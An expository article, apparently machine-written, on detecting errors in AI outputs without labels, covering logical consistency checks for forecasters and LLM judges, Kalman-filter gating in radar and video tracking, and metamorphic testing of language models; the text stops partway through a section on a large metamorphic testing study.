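# Temporal and cross-query consistency checks for finding errors in AI outputs without labels

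## What a contradiction can prove without an answer key

A consistency check compares several outputs of an AI system, such as answers to related questions or detections in successive video frames, and looks for combinations that cannot all be right. It finds errors without needing the correct answers. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same office. At most one can win, so the two chances cannot add up to more than 100%, but here they add up to 120%. We can see the mistake before the vote, without judging either candidate's chances. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces its tests of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, with almost the same example, in which each of the two main American parties has a 60% chance of winning one presidential election.

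The correct chances for the two candidates can sum to at most 100%, but the forecasts sum to 120%. The forecaster has therefore overstated the pair by at least 20 points in total, and at least one of the two by at least 10. The contradiction doesn't show which forecast is wrong, or whether both are. If the correct chances are 60% and 40%, the first forecast is exactly right. If they are 30% and 30%, with a third candidate ahead, both forecasts are wrong. Removing the contradiction also doesn't ensure that the forecasts are accurate. Someone who revises them to 60% and 40% passes the check, but is still far off if the correct chances are 20% and 80%.

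Even a "correct" forecast between 0 and 100% will differ from the outcome, because one candidate will win and the other will lose. Paleka and colleagues therefore require a rule to hold for both the eventual outcomes and the forecasts of an accurate model of the world that accounts for the remaining chance in events. The overstatement of 10 points is an error measured against such a model.

### Why labels are so often missing

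The usual way to find errors is to compare outputs with labels. A label is a record of the ground truth, which here means the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. Often there is no label, and the most common reason is probably cost. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes that LLMs react strongly to small changes of wording and that their failures can be sparse, so a serious test may need millions of inputs, more than anyone can pay people to mark. A team that builds its product on a ready-made model also never had to collect labelled examples for training, so it has none left for testing. Labelling is even harder for camera data because there are so many images. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, estimated that Tesla's cars together see over a hundred times more images in a day than the largest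 image dataset of the time contained.

In other cases, money would not help. Nobody can label a forecast about 2028 before 2028, and if a court jails a suspect, no one will ever learn whether that person would have reoffended on bail. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) examines bail decisions as well as chess, where programs play far better than people. A spectator can see who won a game but cannot check the program's evaluation of a single position. Even where people can judge, they may disagree. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) notes that the human judges in MT-Bench, a widely used collection of comparisons between chatbot answers, agreed with one another only about 80% of the time.

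### The general form

Fluri and colleagues give the reasoning behind the election example a general shape. Take some inputs x₁, …, xₙ that stand in a relation P, and let y₁, …, yₙ be their correct answers. A rule is a guarantee that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ),

where Q is a relation among answers. Now put the system's outputs in place of the y's. If every output were correct, the outputs would simply be the y's, and Q would hold. So if P holds and Q fails, at least one output is wrong. In the election, P is "these two people are running for one office" and Q is "the two chances sum to at most 1". Another of their examples concerns a football tournament: a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least 50% to survive the group stage, since no team wins without surviving. A set of outputs that breaks Q is a violation.

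The tester needs to know P and the link from P to Q, but doesn't need to know any individual y, so the method can be used even on questions that humans can't judge. A single violation proves that there is an error, but a model can pass any number of checks and still be wrong.

Corrada-Emmanuel works out this asymmetry by counting. Without an answer key, a test of ten questions, each with the answer *a* or *b*, has 286 possible score sheets, where a score sheet records how many of the correct answers are *a*, how many of those the test-taker got right, and how many of the *b*'s they got right. Knowing that the test-taker wrote *a* four times and *b* six times leaves 35, which still include a perfect score and a score of zero. A second test-taker's answers rule out nothing more if they are identical to the first's, but a difference on even one question means that the two cannot both be perfect.

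More disagreement supports a stronger conclusion. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the same counting to build an alarm for LLMs that grade other LLMs. The alarm sounds only if at least one judge must be below a standard the user has set, but it cannot identify which one. For example, on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators called ten ties and GPT-4 called three. Using only the totals of each verdict, Corrada-Emmanuel showed that no answer key would put both graders above about 46% accuracy on all three possible verdicts (first answer better, second better, tie).

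### Strict rules and rules of expectation

The reasoning so far assumes that the rule is strict, meaning that correct answers can never break it. Every violation of a strict rule therefore contains an error. Fluri and colleagues mostly use strict rules, accepting that a looser test might find more errors.

A strict check can still have a tolerance, which sets how large a contradiction must be before it is reported. An LLM asked the same question twice may give a candidate 48% and then 50%, and Paleka and colleagues see no reason to discard a forecaster for that. They report a failure only when the probabilities for the two parties total about 110% or more. A total of 105% goes unreported, even though at least one of the forecasts is off by at least 2.5 points.

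A rule of expectation is one that correct answers *usually* satisfy. Kang and colleagues wrote several for video. If a detector marks a car in one frame, loses it in the next and finds it again in the third, it probably missed the car in the middle frame, because cars seldom disappear for a thirtieth of a second. But a passing truck can hide a car for an instant, and then all three outputs are right. A violation is therefore evidence of an error, and its strength depends on how often correct outputs break the rule, which a tester has to measure.

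Kang and colleagues drew 50 alarms at random for each of their rules and inspected them by hand. Depending on the rule, between 88% and 100% of the alarms involved a wrong output from the model. The 88% was for a rule about objects that appear too briefly. All 50 of its alarms reflected a real error, but in six the error was in the step that decides whether two boxes in different frames show the same car. A violation can therefore result from an error in any part of the comparison, including the matching software. The samples are also small, so even a rule with 50 genuine alarms out of 50 could still have a false-alarm share of around 6%.

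A strict rule can also become unreliable in practice. To apply the rule "two questions with the same meaning have the same answer", someone has to produce the second question, usually with another program, and a careless paraphrase changes the meaning. P is then false, and the guarantee no longer holds. Terragni reports a manual review of 937 violations from automated tests of this general kind on three LLMs, in which only about 62% were real faults. In some of the rest, the paraphrase had changed the meaning. In others, the two answers differed but both were acceptable.

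### Counting errors, alarms and misses

A made-up example can define the few standard measures people use to compare checks. A tester collects 100 outputs in 50 pairs, checks each pair against a rule for how its two outputs should relate, and records whether the violation is large, small or absent. The tester later gets the labels and finds that 25 of the outputs are wrong.

| Violation | Pairs | Wrong outputs | Right outputs |
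|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Small | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| None | 40 | 15 | 65 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 75 |

Suppose the tester flags both outputs of every pair with a violation, for a total of 20 outputs. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, is 10 of 20, or 50%. Recall, the share of wrong outputs that the tester flags, is 10 of 25, or 40%. A false alarm is a violation in which every output is correct. If two of the six pairs with a small violation are false alarms, they account for four of the ten correct outputs that were flagged. The other six are each paired with a wrong output. A strict rule would remove the two false alarms but still flag those six, so precision would rise only to 10 of 16, or 62.5%. As in the election problem, each remaining pair certainly contains an error, but one of its two outputs may be correct.

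Flagging only the large violations raises precision to 75% (6 of 8) but cuts recall to 24% (6 of 25). Because these figures depend on the threshold, researchers often report a measure that does not, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output looks more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and the value for the table is about 0.64. For comparison, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for a method that detects wrong answers using repeated answers to the same question.

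AUROC does not reflect how precision falls as errors become rarer. If the table had ten times as many right outputs, spread over the rows in the same proportions, the AUROC would stay at 0.64, but the tester would flag 100 right outputs along with the 10 wrong ones, and precision would fall to 9%. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare complications, and *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports a precision-based measure beside the AUROC for that reason.

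In the bottom row, 15 of the 80 outputs that passed are wrong (19%), compared with 25% of all outputs. Passing was therefore weak evidence that an output was correct.

### Consistency, accuracy, confidence and calibration

Answers that fit together are not always good, but people easily assume they are and so mix up several different properties.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave LLMs medical questions from the Med-HALT benchmark in several equivalent formats. Overall accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, but on more than half of the questions the chosen answer depended on the format. The paper also shows two related models making the same mistake on a question about an infection in a pregnant patient. When the answer options were reordered, one model switched between drugs, while the other always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks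 in pregnancy. A check that compares answers across orderings would flag the first model but not the second. The second model's mistake is a consistent error, meaning a wrong output that satisfies the consistency rule when compared with related outputs.

The confidence a system states when asked how sure it is can be nearly constant, and so nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 paper on the small model Gemma 3 4B, describes models of three to nine billion parameters that report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A consistency check does not have to rely on stated confidence. Some of the detection errors that Kang and colleagues caught with their video rules ranked around the 94th percentile of the detector's own confidence, so a search for uncertain outputs would have missed them.

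A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One possible measure of confidence is self-consistency, the share of repeated answers to one question that match the most common answer. Ding (2026) examined this measure in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average self-consistency of 0.89, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time. Treating self-consistency as the probability of being right would therefore greatly overestimate the model's accuracy. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower self-consistency (0.82) but was right slightly more often (52%).

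Calibration also differs from consistency in a more basic way, because measuring it requires labels. *Position* (2026), which argues for training LLMs for self-consistency, acknowledges this. High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration either. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A forecaster can even be well calibrated and perfectly consistent without knowing anything about the candidates. If the forecaster gives each side a 50% chance in every two-candidate race, the two probabilities always add up to 100%, and exactly half of the candidates win.

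### Where the idea comes from

Software testers had to work without an answer key long before LLMs. They call this the oracle problem, which *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) defines as the difficulty of getting a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct. A standard example is a program that finds the shortest route through a large network, because checking the route by hand is impractical. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running such a program again with the start and finish swapped. If every road can be travelled both ways, the two lengths must match. They also described an earlier tool, the program checker. An output it rejects is definitely wrong, but one it accepts may still be wrong, and the same is true of every check above. Similar checks over time come from the tracking of moving objects. A radar operator has no label for an aircraft's true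 position, only a series of noisy echoes, some of them from birds or rain. A tracker uses earlier echoes to predict where the next one should fall and treats an echo far from that point as suspect, though a real aircraft sometimes turns more sharply than the prediction allowed.

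## How radar and vision trackers reject implausible measurements

Most trackers predict an object's motion with a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter keeps an estimate of the object's position and velocity, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Engineers call the difference between a measurement and its predicted value the innovation. If an innovation is much larger than known noise can explain, either the measurement came from something other than the object or the prediction was wrong.

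### One cycle of the filter

Suppose a radar scans once a second and follows a small drone. After the last scan, the filter estimated that the drone was 100 metres east and 50 metres north of a marker, flying east at 10 metres a second. *Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters* (Li and Bar-Shalom, 1996) gives the equations for the next cycle.

1. **Predict the state.** The state x̂ lists what the filter estimates, here two coordinates of position and two of velocity. The covariance matrix P describes its uncertainty. A motion model F carries both forward: x̂⁻ = Fx̂ and P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q. The drone should now be at (110, 50). Q adds uncertainty for whatever the model leaves out, such as gusts of wind. Say the predicted position has a variance of 3 square metres in the east–west direction and 5 in the north–south direction.
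2. **Predict the measurement.** This radar measures only position, so a matrix H picks the position out of the state: ẑ = Hx̂⁻ = (110, 50).
3. **Form the innovation.** An echo arrives at z = (113, 54), so the innovation is v = z − ẑ = (3, 4). Its covariance S adds the radar's own noise R to the uncertainty of the prediction: S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R. If R has variances of 1 and 4, then S = diag(4, 9), and innovations should have standard deviations of 2 metres east–west and 3 metres north–south.
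4. **Scale it.** The filter computes d² = vᵀS⁻¹v. With this S, that is 3²/4 + 4²/9 = 4.03.
5. **Update or coast.** If d² is below a threshold, the filter moves its estimate toward the echo. The gain W = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹ sets how far: x̂ = x̂⁻ + Wv, and the uncertainty shrinks to P⁻ − WSWᵀ. Here the gain on position is 3/4 to the east and 5/9 to the north, so the new estimate is about (112.3, 52.2). If no echo passes, the filter coasts, which means that it keeps x̂⁻ and P⁻ and waits for the next scan.

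The threshold is set using the distribution of d² for correct measurements. If the filter's model is right, the innovation is Gaussian with covariance S. Hendeby and Karlsson (2019) show in *Target Tracking Le 3* that dividing out S leaves independent standard normal variables. The sum of their squares is d², so d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each dimension of the measurement. In two dimensions, the d² of a correct measurement exceeds a threshold τ with probability e^(−τ/2). Setting this probability to 5% gives τ = 5.99, and setting it to 1% gives τ = 9.21. The region inside the threshold is called the gate, and with this S it is an ellipse around the prediction.

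| Innovation (east, north) | d² | 95% gate (5.99) | 99% gate (9.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 4.03 | passes | passes |
| (0, 7) | 5.44 | passes | passes |
| (6, 0) | 9.00 | refused | passes |
| (7, 0) | 12.25 | refused | refused |

An echo 7 metres north of the prediction passes both gates, while one 7 metres east passes neither, because the predicted error is larger from north to south than from east to west. A rectangular gate, which allows, say, three standard deviations in each direction separately, needs less computation. But it would accept an innovation of (5, 8), which has a d² of 13.4.

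A gate enforces a rule of expectation, meaning one that correct measurements sometimes break. Unlike the video rules in the last section, a gate has a false-alarm rate that is known in advance. At one echo a second, a 95% gate rejects a correct echo about every 20 seconds, and a 99% gate about every 100 seconds. Those rates hold only if S is correct. The share of rejected echoes that are wrong also depends on how many stray echoes there are.

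### Choosing among echoes, and deciding whether anything is there

Several echoes may land in one gate, including false ones, which radar engineers call clutter. The simplest tracker assumes that the echo with the smallest d², the nearest neighbour, is the target's. Li and Bar-Shalom derived how often this assumption is right. For one set of values they describe as typical, the radar detects the target on 70% of scans and a 99% gate contains almost three false echoes on average. Their formulas then give a 44% chance that the nearest echo is the target's, a 54% chance that it is false, and a 2% chance that the gate is empty.

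Probabilistic data association is a softer method that uses every echo in the gate and weights each by how well it fits the prediction. Orguner's *Target Tracking* gives the weights. Suppose the radar detects the drone on 90% of scans, the gate admits 99% of true echoes, and clutter averages one false echo per 1,000 square metres. Two echoes arrive with innovations (1, 1) and (3, 4). The first gets a weight of about 86%, the second about 14%, and the possibility that both are clutter about 0.5%. The filter then updates as if it had received one echo with an innovation of about (1.3, 1.4), and adds some uncertainty because the two echoes differ.

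The tracker must also decide whether there is an object at all. Each echo that no existing track uses starts a tentative track, which the tracker confirms only after M hits in N scans. Both lectures use the example of two hits in the first two scans, followed by at least two in the next three. Requiring repeated hits separates real targets from clutter far better than a single gate could. Suppose clutter falls in a tentative track's gate on 10% of scans, independently each time. A track that began with a false echo has a 10% chance of a second hit and a 2.8% chance of passing the next stage, so the tracker confirms it only 0.28% of the time. A track that began with a real target, which produces a hit on 90% of scans, passes both stages 87% of the time.

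Trackers delete a confirmed track after a set number of misses. They may also delete it if its gate grows too large. The gate grows because the uncertainty P increases at every scan without an update. If coasting doubled both standard deviations in the drone example, the innovation (7, 0) would have a d² of 3.06 and would pass easily. Clutter is therefore more likely to fall inside the gate of a track that has lost its target.

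The M-of-N rule counts hits but ignores how well they fit, and Orguner gives an example of a smooth track and a jagged one that the rule treats as equal. A tracker can instead score each track by the logarithm of how many times more probable the measurements are if they come from a real target than if they are all false alarms. With the drone's numbers, an echo at (1, 1) adds 3.0 to the score and one at (3, 4) adds 1.2. An echo at (6, 0) subtracts 1.3, although it passed the 99% gate, and a miss subtracts 2.2. The tracker confirms the track when the score rises above an upper limit and deletes it when the score falls below a lower one.

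The total can also grow so large that it falls too slowly after misses begin. If 100 good scans have each added 2 points, it takes about 90 misses to bring the score back to zero. Hendeby and Karlsson list several remedies, including counting only the most recent scans, discounting old ones, capping the total, and deleting a track whose score has dropped too far below its maximum.

### The same parts in video

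Vision trackers use detections from a neural network in place of radar echoes. A detection is a box around an object, usually with a confidence score. SORT, a tracker from 2016, runs one Kalman filter per object and matches the predicted boxes to the detected ones by how much they overlap. DeepSORT, from 2017, also compares their appearance, so that a person who walks behind a pillar can keep the same identity. ByteTrack, from 2021, uses a second round of matching to link low-confidence boxes to existing tracks, since a partly hidden object often gets a low score.

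Newer systems combine more tests. When a robot crosses between air and water, splashes and bubbles can hide the tracker's target for several frames. In *Continuous Ground-Truth Construction and a Recovery Policy for Air-Water Robotic Tracking*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) let a detection update the filter only if it passes four gates: the network's confidence, the scaled innovation d², the shift of the box's centre, and the change in its size. Otherwise, the filter continues on its predictions alone. Each added gate also rejects some correct detections. If four gates each passed 99% of correct detections independently, about 4% would fail at least one.

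On 18 videos of such crossings, the average overlap between the tracker's box and the true one rose from 46.95% to 49.90%. This gain can't all be attributed to the gates, because the same change also altered which earlier pictures of the target the tracker compares with the current frame, and the paper does not test the gates separately. On two ordinary tracking benchmarks, the new version was slightly worse, by 0.35 and 0.42 points.

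A filter can also fill in for a missing measurement. When a detector misses an object it recently detected with high confidence, *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) uses the filter's predicted box for at most two frames. A tester could instead report the missed detection as an error. The prediction doesn't count as a measurement, so the filter's uncertainty keeps growing. Average precision, a standard detection score, rose from 0.577 to 0.617 when this step was added, though part of the gain may have come from running the detector on more frames (81% against 74%). In pilot runs, using predicted boxes for five or eight frames lowered accuracy because old boxes remained after the objects had moved on. Even a short prediction can be wrong if a pedestrian suddenly steps sideways.

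### Testing a whole window of measurements

A gate tests each measurement separately, so it can miss a filter whose errors are consistently a little larger than it predicts. Suppose ten two-dimensional measurements in a row each have a d² of 3.5. All ten pass the 95% gate, and a correct measurement exceeds 3.5 about 17% of the time. But if the filter's model is right, successive innovations are independent, and the sum of their d² values follows a chi-square distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. That sum averages 20 and exceeds 31.4 only 5% of the time. Here it is 35, and a sum at least that large occurs about 2% of the time. This raises an alarm at the 95% level but not at the 99% level, where the limit is 37.6.

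The sum doesn't use the direction of the innovations, which can help to find the cause. If all ten innovations point the same way, the filter or the sensor probably has a bias. The average of ten independent innovations has covariance S/10, so a tester can compute 10v̄ᵀS⁻¹v̄, where v̄ is the average innovation, and compare it with the two-dimensional thresholds. Ten identical innovations with a d² of 3.5 give 35, far above the 99% limit of 9.21. If the innovations scatter in all directions and average near zero, the more likely cause is noise larger than S. Neither test catches a drift slow enough for the filter to follow, because the estimate moves with the error and the innovations stay small.

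### When the gate refuses a correct measurement

Suppose the drone turns sharply and flies north. A second later it is at (100, 60), but the filter predicted (110, 50). Although the echo is accurate, its innovation is (−10, 10) and its d² is 36.1, so the gate rejects it and the filter coasts east. After another second the prediction is (120, 50) and the drone is at (100, 70), so the innovation has doubled. A 99% gate would accept the drone's echo at that point only if the standard deviations in S were about four times their original size.

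The tracker can still recover if it keeps the echoes it rejects. In the procedure Hendeby and Karlsson describe, unused echoes start new tentative tracks, so a second track soon forms on the drone's northward path while the first one ends. The tracker then follows the drone again but may treat it as a different target. For targets that manoeuvre often, engineers commonly use an interacting multiple model filter, which runs several motion models at once, such as straight flight and a steady turn, and gives more weight to whichever predicts best.

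Another remedy is to loosen the gate where rejecting a measurement would do serious harm. Francesch Huc and D'Amico (2026), in *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter*, estimate the orientation and orbit of an unfamiliar spacecraft from camera images. Small orientation errors build up over time, so the filter removes them by comparing the current image with a much older one that showed the same side of the spacecraft. After a long drift, even a correct comparison produces a large innovation, so the researchers accept values of d² up to 40 instead of the usual 99% limit of 11.3 in three dimensions. In simulations without these comparisons, the median orientation error rose from 2.5° to 10.9°.

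The same filter uses a very tight gate for distinctive points that it follows across several images, accepting a set of observations only if d² is below half of the 95% limit. If the noise model were exact, this gate would reject about a third of the correct sets of the shortest permitted length. Up to 30 sets can enter each update, so losing these probably does little harm. The researchers found this setting by trial and error in simulation, so the two gates reflect the practical consequences of each kind of mistake more than the chi-square theory.

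### Overconfidence that sustains itself

The gate's width depends on the filter's estimate of its uncertainty. If that estimate is too small, the gate is too narrow, and the filter rejects measurements that would have corrected it. In two dimensions, if the standard deviations in S are too small by a factor c, a nominal 99% gate rejects a share 0.01^(1/c²) of correct measurements, which is 32% for c = 2 and 60% for c = 3. These figures assume that the prediction is still centred on the right place. After several rejections in a row it may not be, and then the true share is higher. Li and Bar-Shalom point out that the Gaussian assumption behind the gate becomes less accurate as a filter diverges from its target, so the stated false-alarm rate becomes less reliable too.

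Overconfidence often comes from counting the same evidence twice. Neighbouring images of a spacecraft share many features, so the errors in measurements from them are correlated, but the equations treat those errors as independent and reduce the uncertainty too much. Francesch Huc and D'Amico counter this by enlarging the orbit's covariance by 0.6% at every step. In simulation, where the true orbit is known, they divided the squared error of the estimate by its computed variance. The ratio should average about 1, but it was 2.1 with the correction and 6.6 without it. The median error in the orbit was 0.9% of the range in both cases, so it would not have revealed the difference. The worst 5% of errors started at 1.8% of the range with the correction and 2.4% without it.

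Instead of rejecting an implausible measurement, a filter can give it less weight the further it is from the prediction. The spacecraft filter does this for some of its measurements. When d² exceeds the 99% limit, it multiplies the measurement noise by d² divided by that limit, then updates as usual. For the drone's turn, where d² was 36.1, this method multiplies the radar noise by 3.9 and moves the estimate about 4.3 metres west and 2.4 metres north, whereas a hard gate would have left the estimate unchanged.

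With this method, a false echo also moves the estimate, but only by a limited amount. In the drone example, an error purely to the east can shift the estimate by at most about 5.3 metres, which happens when the echo is roughly 10 metres away. An echo 100 metres away shifts it by only about 1 metre. The method suits a filter whose predictions are often wrong, but a hard gate is better in heavy clutter because many small wrong corrections can add up.

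### Why accepted measurements look too good

Engineers often judge a filter by the average of d², which should equal the number of dimensions. A lower average suggests that the filter overstates its uncertainty, and a higher average suggests the opposite. But if they average only the measurements that passed a gate, the result will be too low even for a perfect filter, because the gate removes the largest values.

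For a two-dimensional measurement, we can work out the size of the effect in a few lines. A correct d² then has an exponential distribution with an average of 2. Exponential distributions have a convenient property: values that exceed a threshold exceed it by the same average amount as the overall average. The measurements that a 95% gate refuses therefore average 5.99 + 2 = 7.99. If the accepted ones average m, then

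2 = 0.95m + 0.05 × 7.99,

so m = 1.685. With a 99% gate the same calculation gives 1.907. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, derived the general result for any number of dimensions, and his simulations gave 1.684 and 1.907.

Choosing the nearest neighbour lowers the average further. For a 95% gate, Or calculated that the chosen candidate has an average d² of 0.91 when there are two candidates and 0.19 when there are ten. He assumed that all the candidates have the same distribution as correct measurements that passed the gate. Clutter would spread more evenly across the gate, so the exact figures would differ in practice, but taking the smallest of several values always lowers the average.

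The bias does harm when a filter tunes itself. In a simulation by Or, a filter adjusted its measurement noise until the average d² of accepted measurements reached 2. The true noise scale was 1, but the filter settled at 0.797, which narrowed its 95% gate so that it accepted only 91.0% of measurements. Dividing d² by 0.842, the ratio of 1.685 to 2, before comparing it with the target brought the noise scale to 1.042 and the share of measurements accepted to 93.9%. The average position error also fell from 4.9 to 4.1, but the margins of error overlap, so the evidence for better tracking is weaker than the evidence for a better noise estimate.

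The windowed test needs the same adjustment. Ten accepted measurements from a correct filter with a 95% gate have an average sum of 16.8, so the usual limit of 31.4 is too lenient. If clutter is rare, it is simpler to compute the sum from all measurements before gating.

### A language model as the sensor

In *Language as a Sensor*, Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot could treat a remark such as "I left my backpack on the table" as another noisy measurement of an object's location. Their system divides a room into small cubes, keeps a probability that the object is in each one, and combines evidence from the robot's camera and the remark. It is not a gated Kalman filter, but like a Kalman filter, it needs an accurate estimate of each measurement's uncertainty.

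An ordinary language model didn't provide an accurate covariance. The researchers gave it a description of the scene and the object that the remark referred to, and asked for a location and a covariance. They divided its squared errors by the claimed covariance, as in d². In three dimensions, the result should average 3 if the covariances are accurate. It averaged 72 on one set of indoor scenes and 172 on another, although a few extreme errors raised both figures considerably. Enlarging all the covariances by one fitted factor reduced the averages to 4.2 and 9.9. A network that the researchers trained for the task did much better, averaging 1.8 and 3.4.

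They next combined each set of estimates with camera images and measured how much more probability the resulting map gave to the true location than a uniform guess would. The scale is logarithmic, and 0 means no improvement. In 44 runs in which the object appeared on camera at some point, the camera alone averaged −0.60. Adding the language model's estimates lowered the average to −1.85, while adding the trained network's raised it to 3.77. Naveen and colleagues conclude that the robot would have done better ignoring language than using the overconfident estimates.

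Their other results don't support such a strong conclusion. In the same 44 runs, the map ended with substantial probability on the true location in 36% of runs with the language model and in none with the camera alone. It ended with less probability there than a uniform guess would give in 39% of runs with the language model and 80% with the camera alone. In the ten runs where the camera never saw the object, the language model also improved the logarithmic measure, from −5.20 to −2.93. The overconfident estimates helped in many runs, but when they were wrong they could remove almost all probability from the true location, which a logarithmic average penalises severely.

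Checking for disagreement might have caught some of those failures. The system has no gate to reject remarks that conflict with the camera data, and the researchers suggest detecting persistent disagreement between language and vision as future work. A windowed test does this for radar, but here it would need a more reliable covariance than the language model supplied.

### What carries over to other AI outputs

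Suppose a language model reads a reservoir's water level from a daily report. Yesterday's level predicts today's, and the usual daily change shows how far off that prediction is likely to be. If the level normally moves by a few centimetres, a reading 3 metres higher than yesterday's is suspect. Several smaller differences in the same direction may reveal a fault that none of them shows alone, such as a misread unit or a change in the report's format. Whoever runs the check should keep the rejected readings, because a flood would look like an error at first and an error rate computed only from accepted readings would be too low.

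In this example, the level changes in a predictable way. Most questions people ask a language model have no such motion model. The boiling point of ethanol doesn't change, so we can predict only that a second answer should match the first, and a repeated mistake would also match. For questions with related answers, a logical or numerical rule has to replace the motion model.

Language models also lack the known noise level that a radar has. An engineer can measure a radar's errors against a target at a known position and expect similar errors the next day. A language model's errors vary with the topic and the wording, and the robot experiment shows that a model's own uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong. A tester therefore can't take a threshold from a chi-square table and has to set it from the differences observed on questions with known answers. Even that threshold may fail on a new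 kind of question, as the fitted factor did in unfamiliar rooms.

Adding up evidence is riskier for the same reason. The limit of 31.4 for ten measurements assumes that their errors are independent. If all ten were copies of one measurement, the sum would exceed the limit whenever the single d² exceeded 3.14, which happens by chance 21% of the time instead of 5%. Ten answers from one language model are not exact copies, but they come from the same training and can share a mistake, so ten suspicious results may be little more evidence than one.

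## Choosing a rule that correct answers must obey

Where no motion model can predict the next answer, testers usually turn to metamorphic testing, which Chen and colleagues devised for ordinary programs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, divide it into four steps. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, give an example with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

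1. Choose a source input. Here it is a passage, "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", and a question about which features glaciers form. The model must answer from the passage alone or write "unknown".
2. Transform the input. The testing tool adds random spaces, which don't affect the meaning.
3. Run the system on both inputs. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces.
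4. Compare the outputs with the rule. The answers should match, and they don't, so at least one is wrong.

The wrong answer is "cirque", because the passage doesn't say that glaciers form cirques. Glaciers do carve them, so a person marking from general knowledge could easily have picked the other answer as the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues also used the first output to choose the next input. In one example, a program looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it searches. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place. A common mistake in such programs is to skip an entry next to the point where the list splits, so the next tests look up the neighbours of 25. The program should find 18 in fifth place and 40 in seventh, but it reports that neither is in the list. Searching for 25 again would not have revealed this error. It therefore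 helps to consider which mistakes a system is likely to make before choosing a rule.

### Types of rules

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 distinct relations from the literature on language software. Most require the answer to stay the same, and the next largest group requires it to change. The table adds some types that are common elsewhere and, for each type, describes a useless system that would pass.

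| Type | Related inputs | Correct outputs must | A useless system that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sameness | A yes/no question and a paraphrase of it | Match | Always answers "yes" |
| Opposition | "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 91 composite?" | Differ | Confuses the two words |
| Order | A film review, and the same review with praise added | Not fall in sentiment score | Gives every review the same score |
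| Arithmetic | The chance of rain tomorrow, and the chance of no rain | Add up to 100% | Always answers 50% |
| Symmetry | "Is Ana married to Ben?" and "Is Ben married to Ana?" | Match | Always answers "no" |
| Round trip | An English sentence, translated into French and back | Keep the original meaning | Returns the text unchanged |
| Persistence | Successive video frames of a parked car | Include the car in every frame | Draws the same box in every video |

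A few rules of different types are more useful than many of one type. A model that always answers "yes" passes every paraphrase check but fails every negation check, because it accepts both that 91 is prime and that it is composite. Similarly, a model that always picks the first option of a multiple-choice question passes if the tester rewords the question but fails if the tester reorders the options.

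Real models show a milder form of this problem. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to five models in several forms, including "Do you agree that…?" and "Do you disagree that…?". A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of these two. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" 2,279 times to the "agree" form and 2,004 times to the "disagree" form. The total, 4,283, exceeds the number of questions by 889, so the model must have answered "yes" to both forms of at least 26% of the questions. The same calculation gives minimums of 20% to 30% for three of the other models. Only GPT-4o's totals sum to nearly the number of questions, though it could still have been inconsistent on individual questions. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English, which fits his comparison of yes/no questions with questions that offer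 two named options, but doesn't fit these totals.

Rules of one type can also differ in strength. Zheng and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, since a weak rule misses failures and a strong one gives false alarms. For example, if sentence A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, but Cho and colleagues tested a weaker rule that only required the model not to call A and C contradictory. A model that wrongly finds no relation between A and C passes, and the three models in the study almost never violated the rule. When "The movie was great" is changed to "The movie was superb", a sentiment label of "positive" shouldn't change, but a numerical score may reasonably rise, so requiring the same score would be too strong.

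### A study with 560,000 tests

Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of their 191 relations for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. For each task, they drew 1,000 examples from a labelled dataset. They then ran 561,267 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and the open model Hermes 2.

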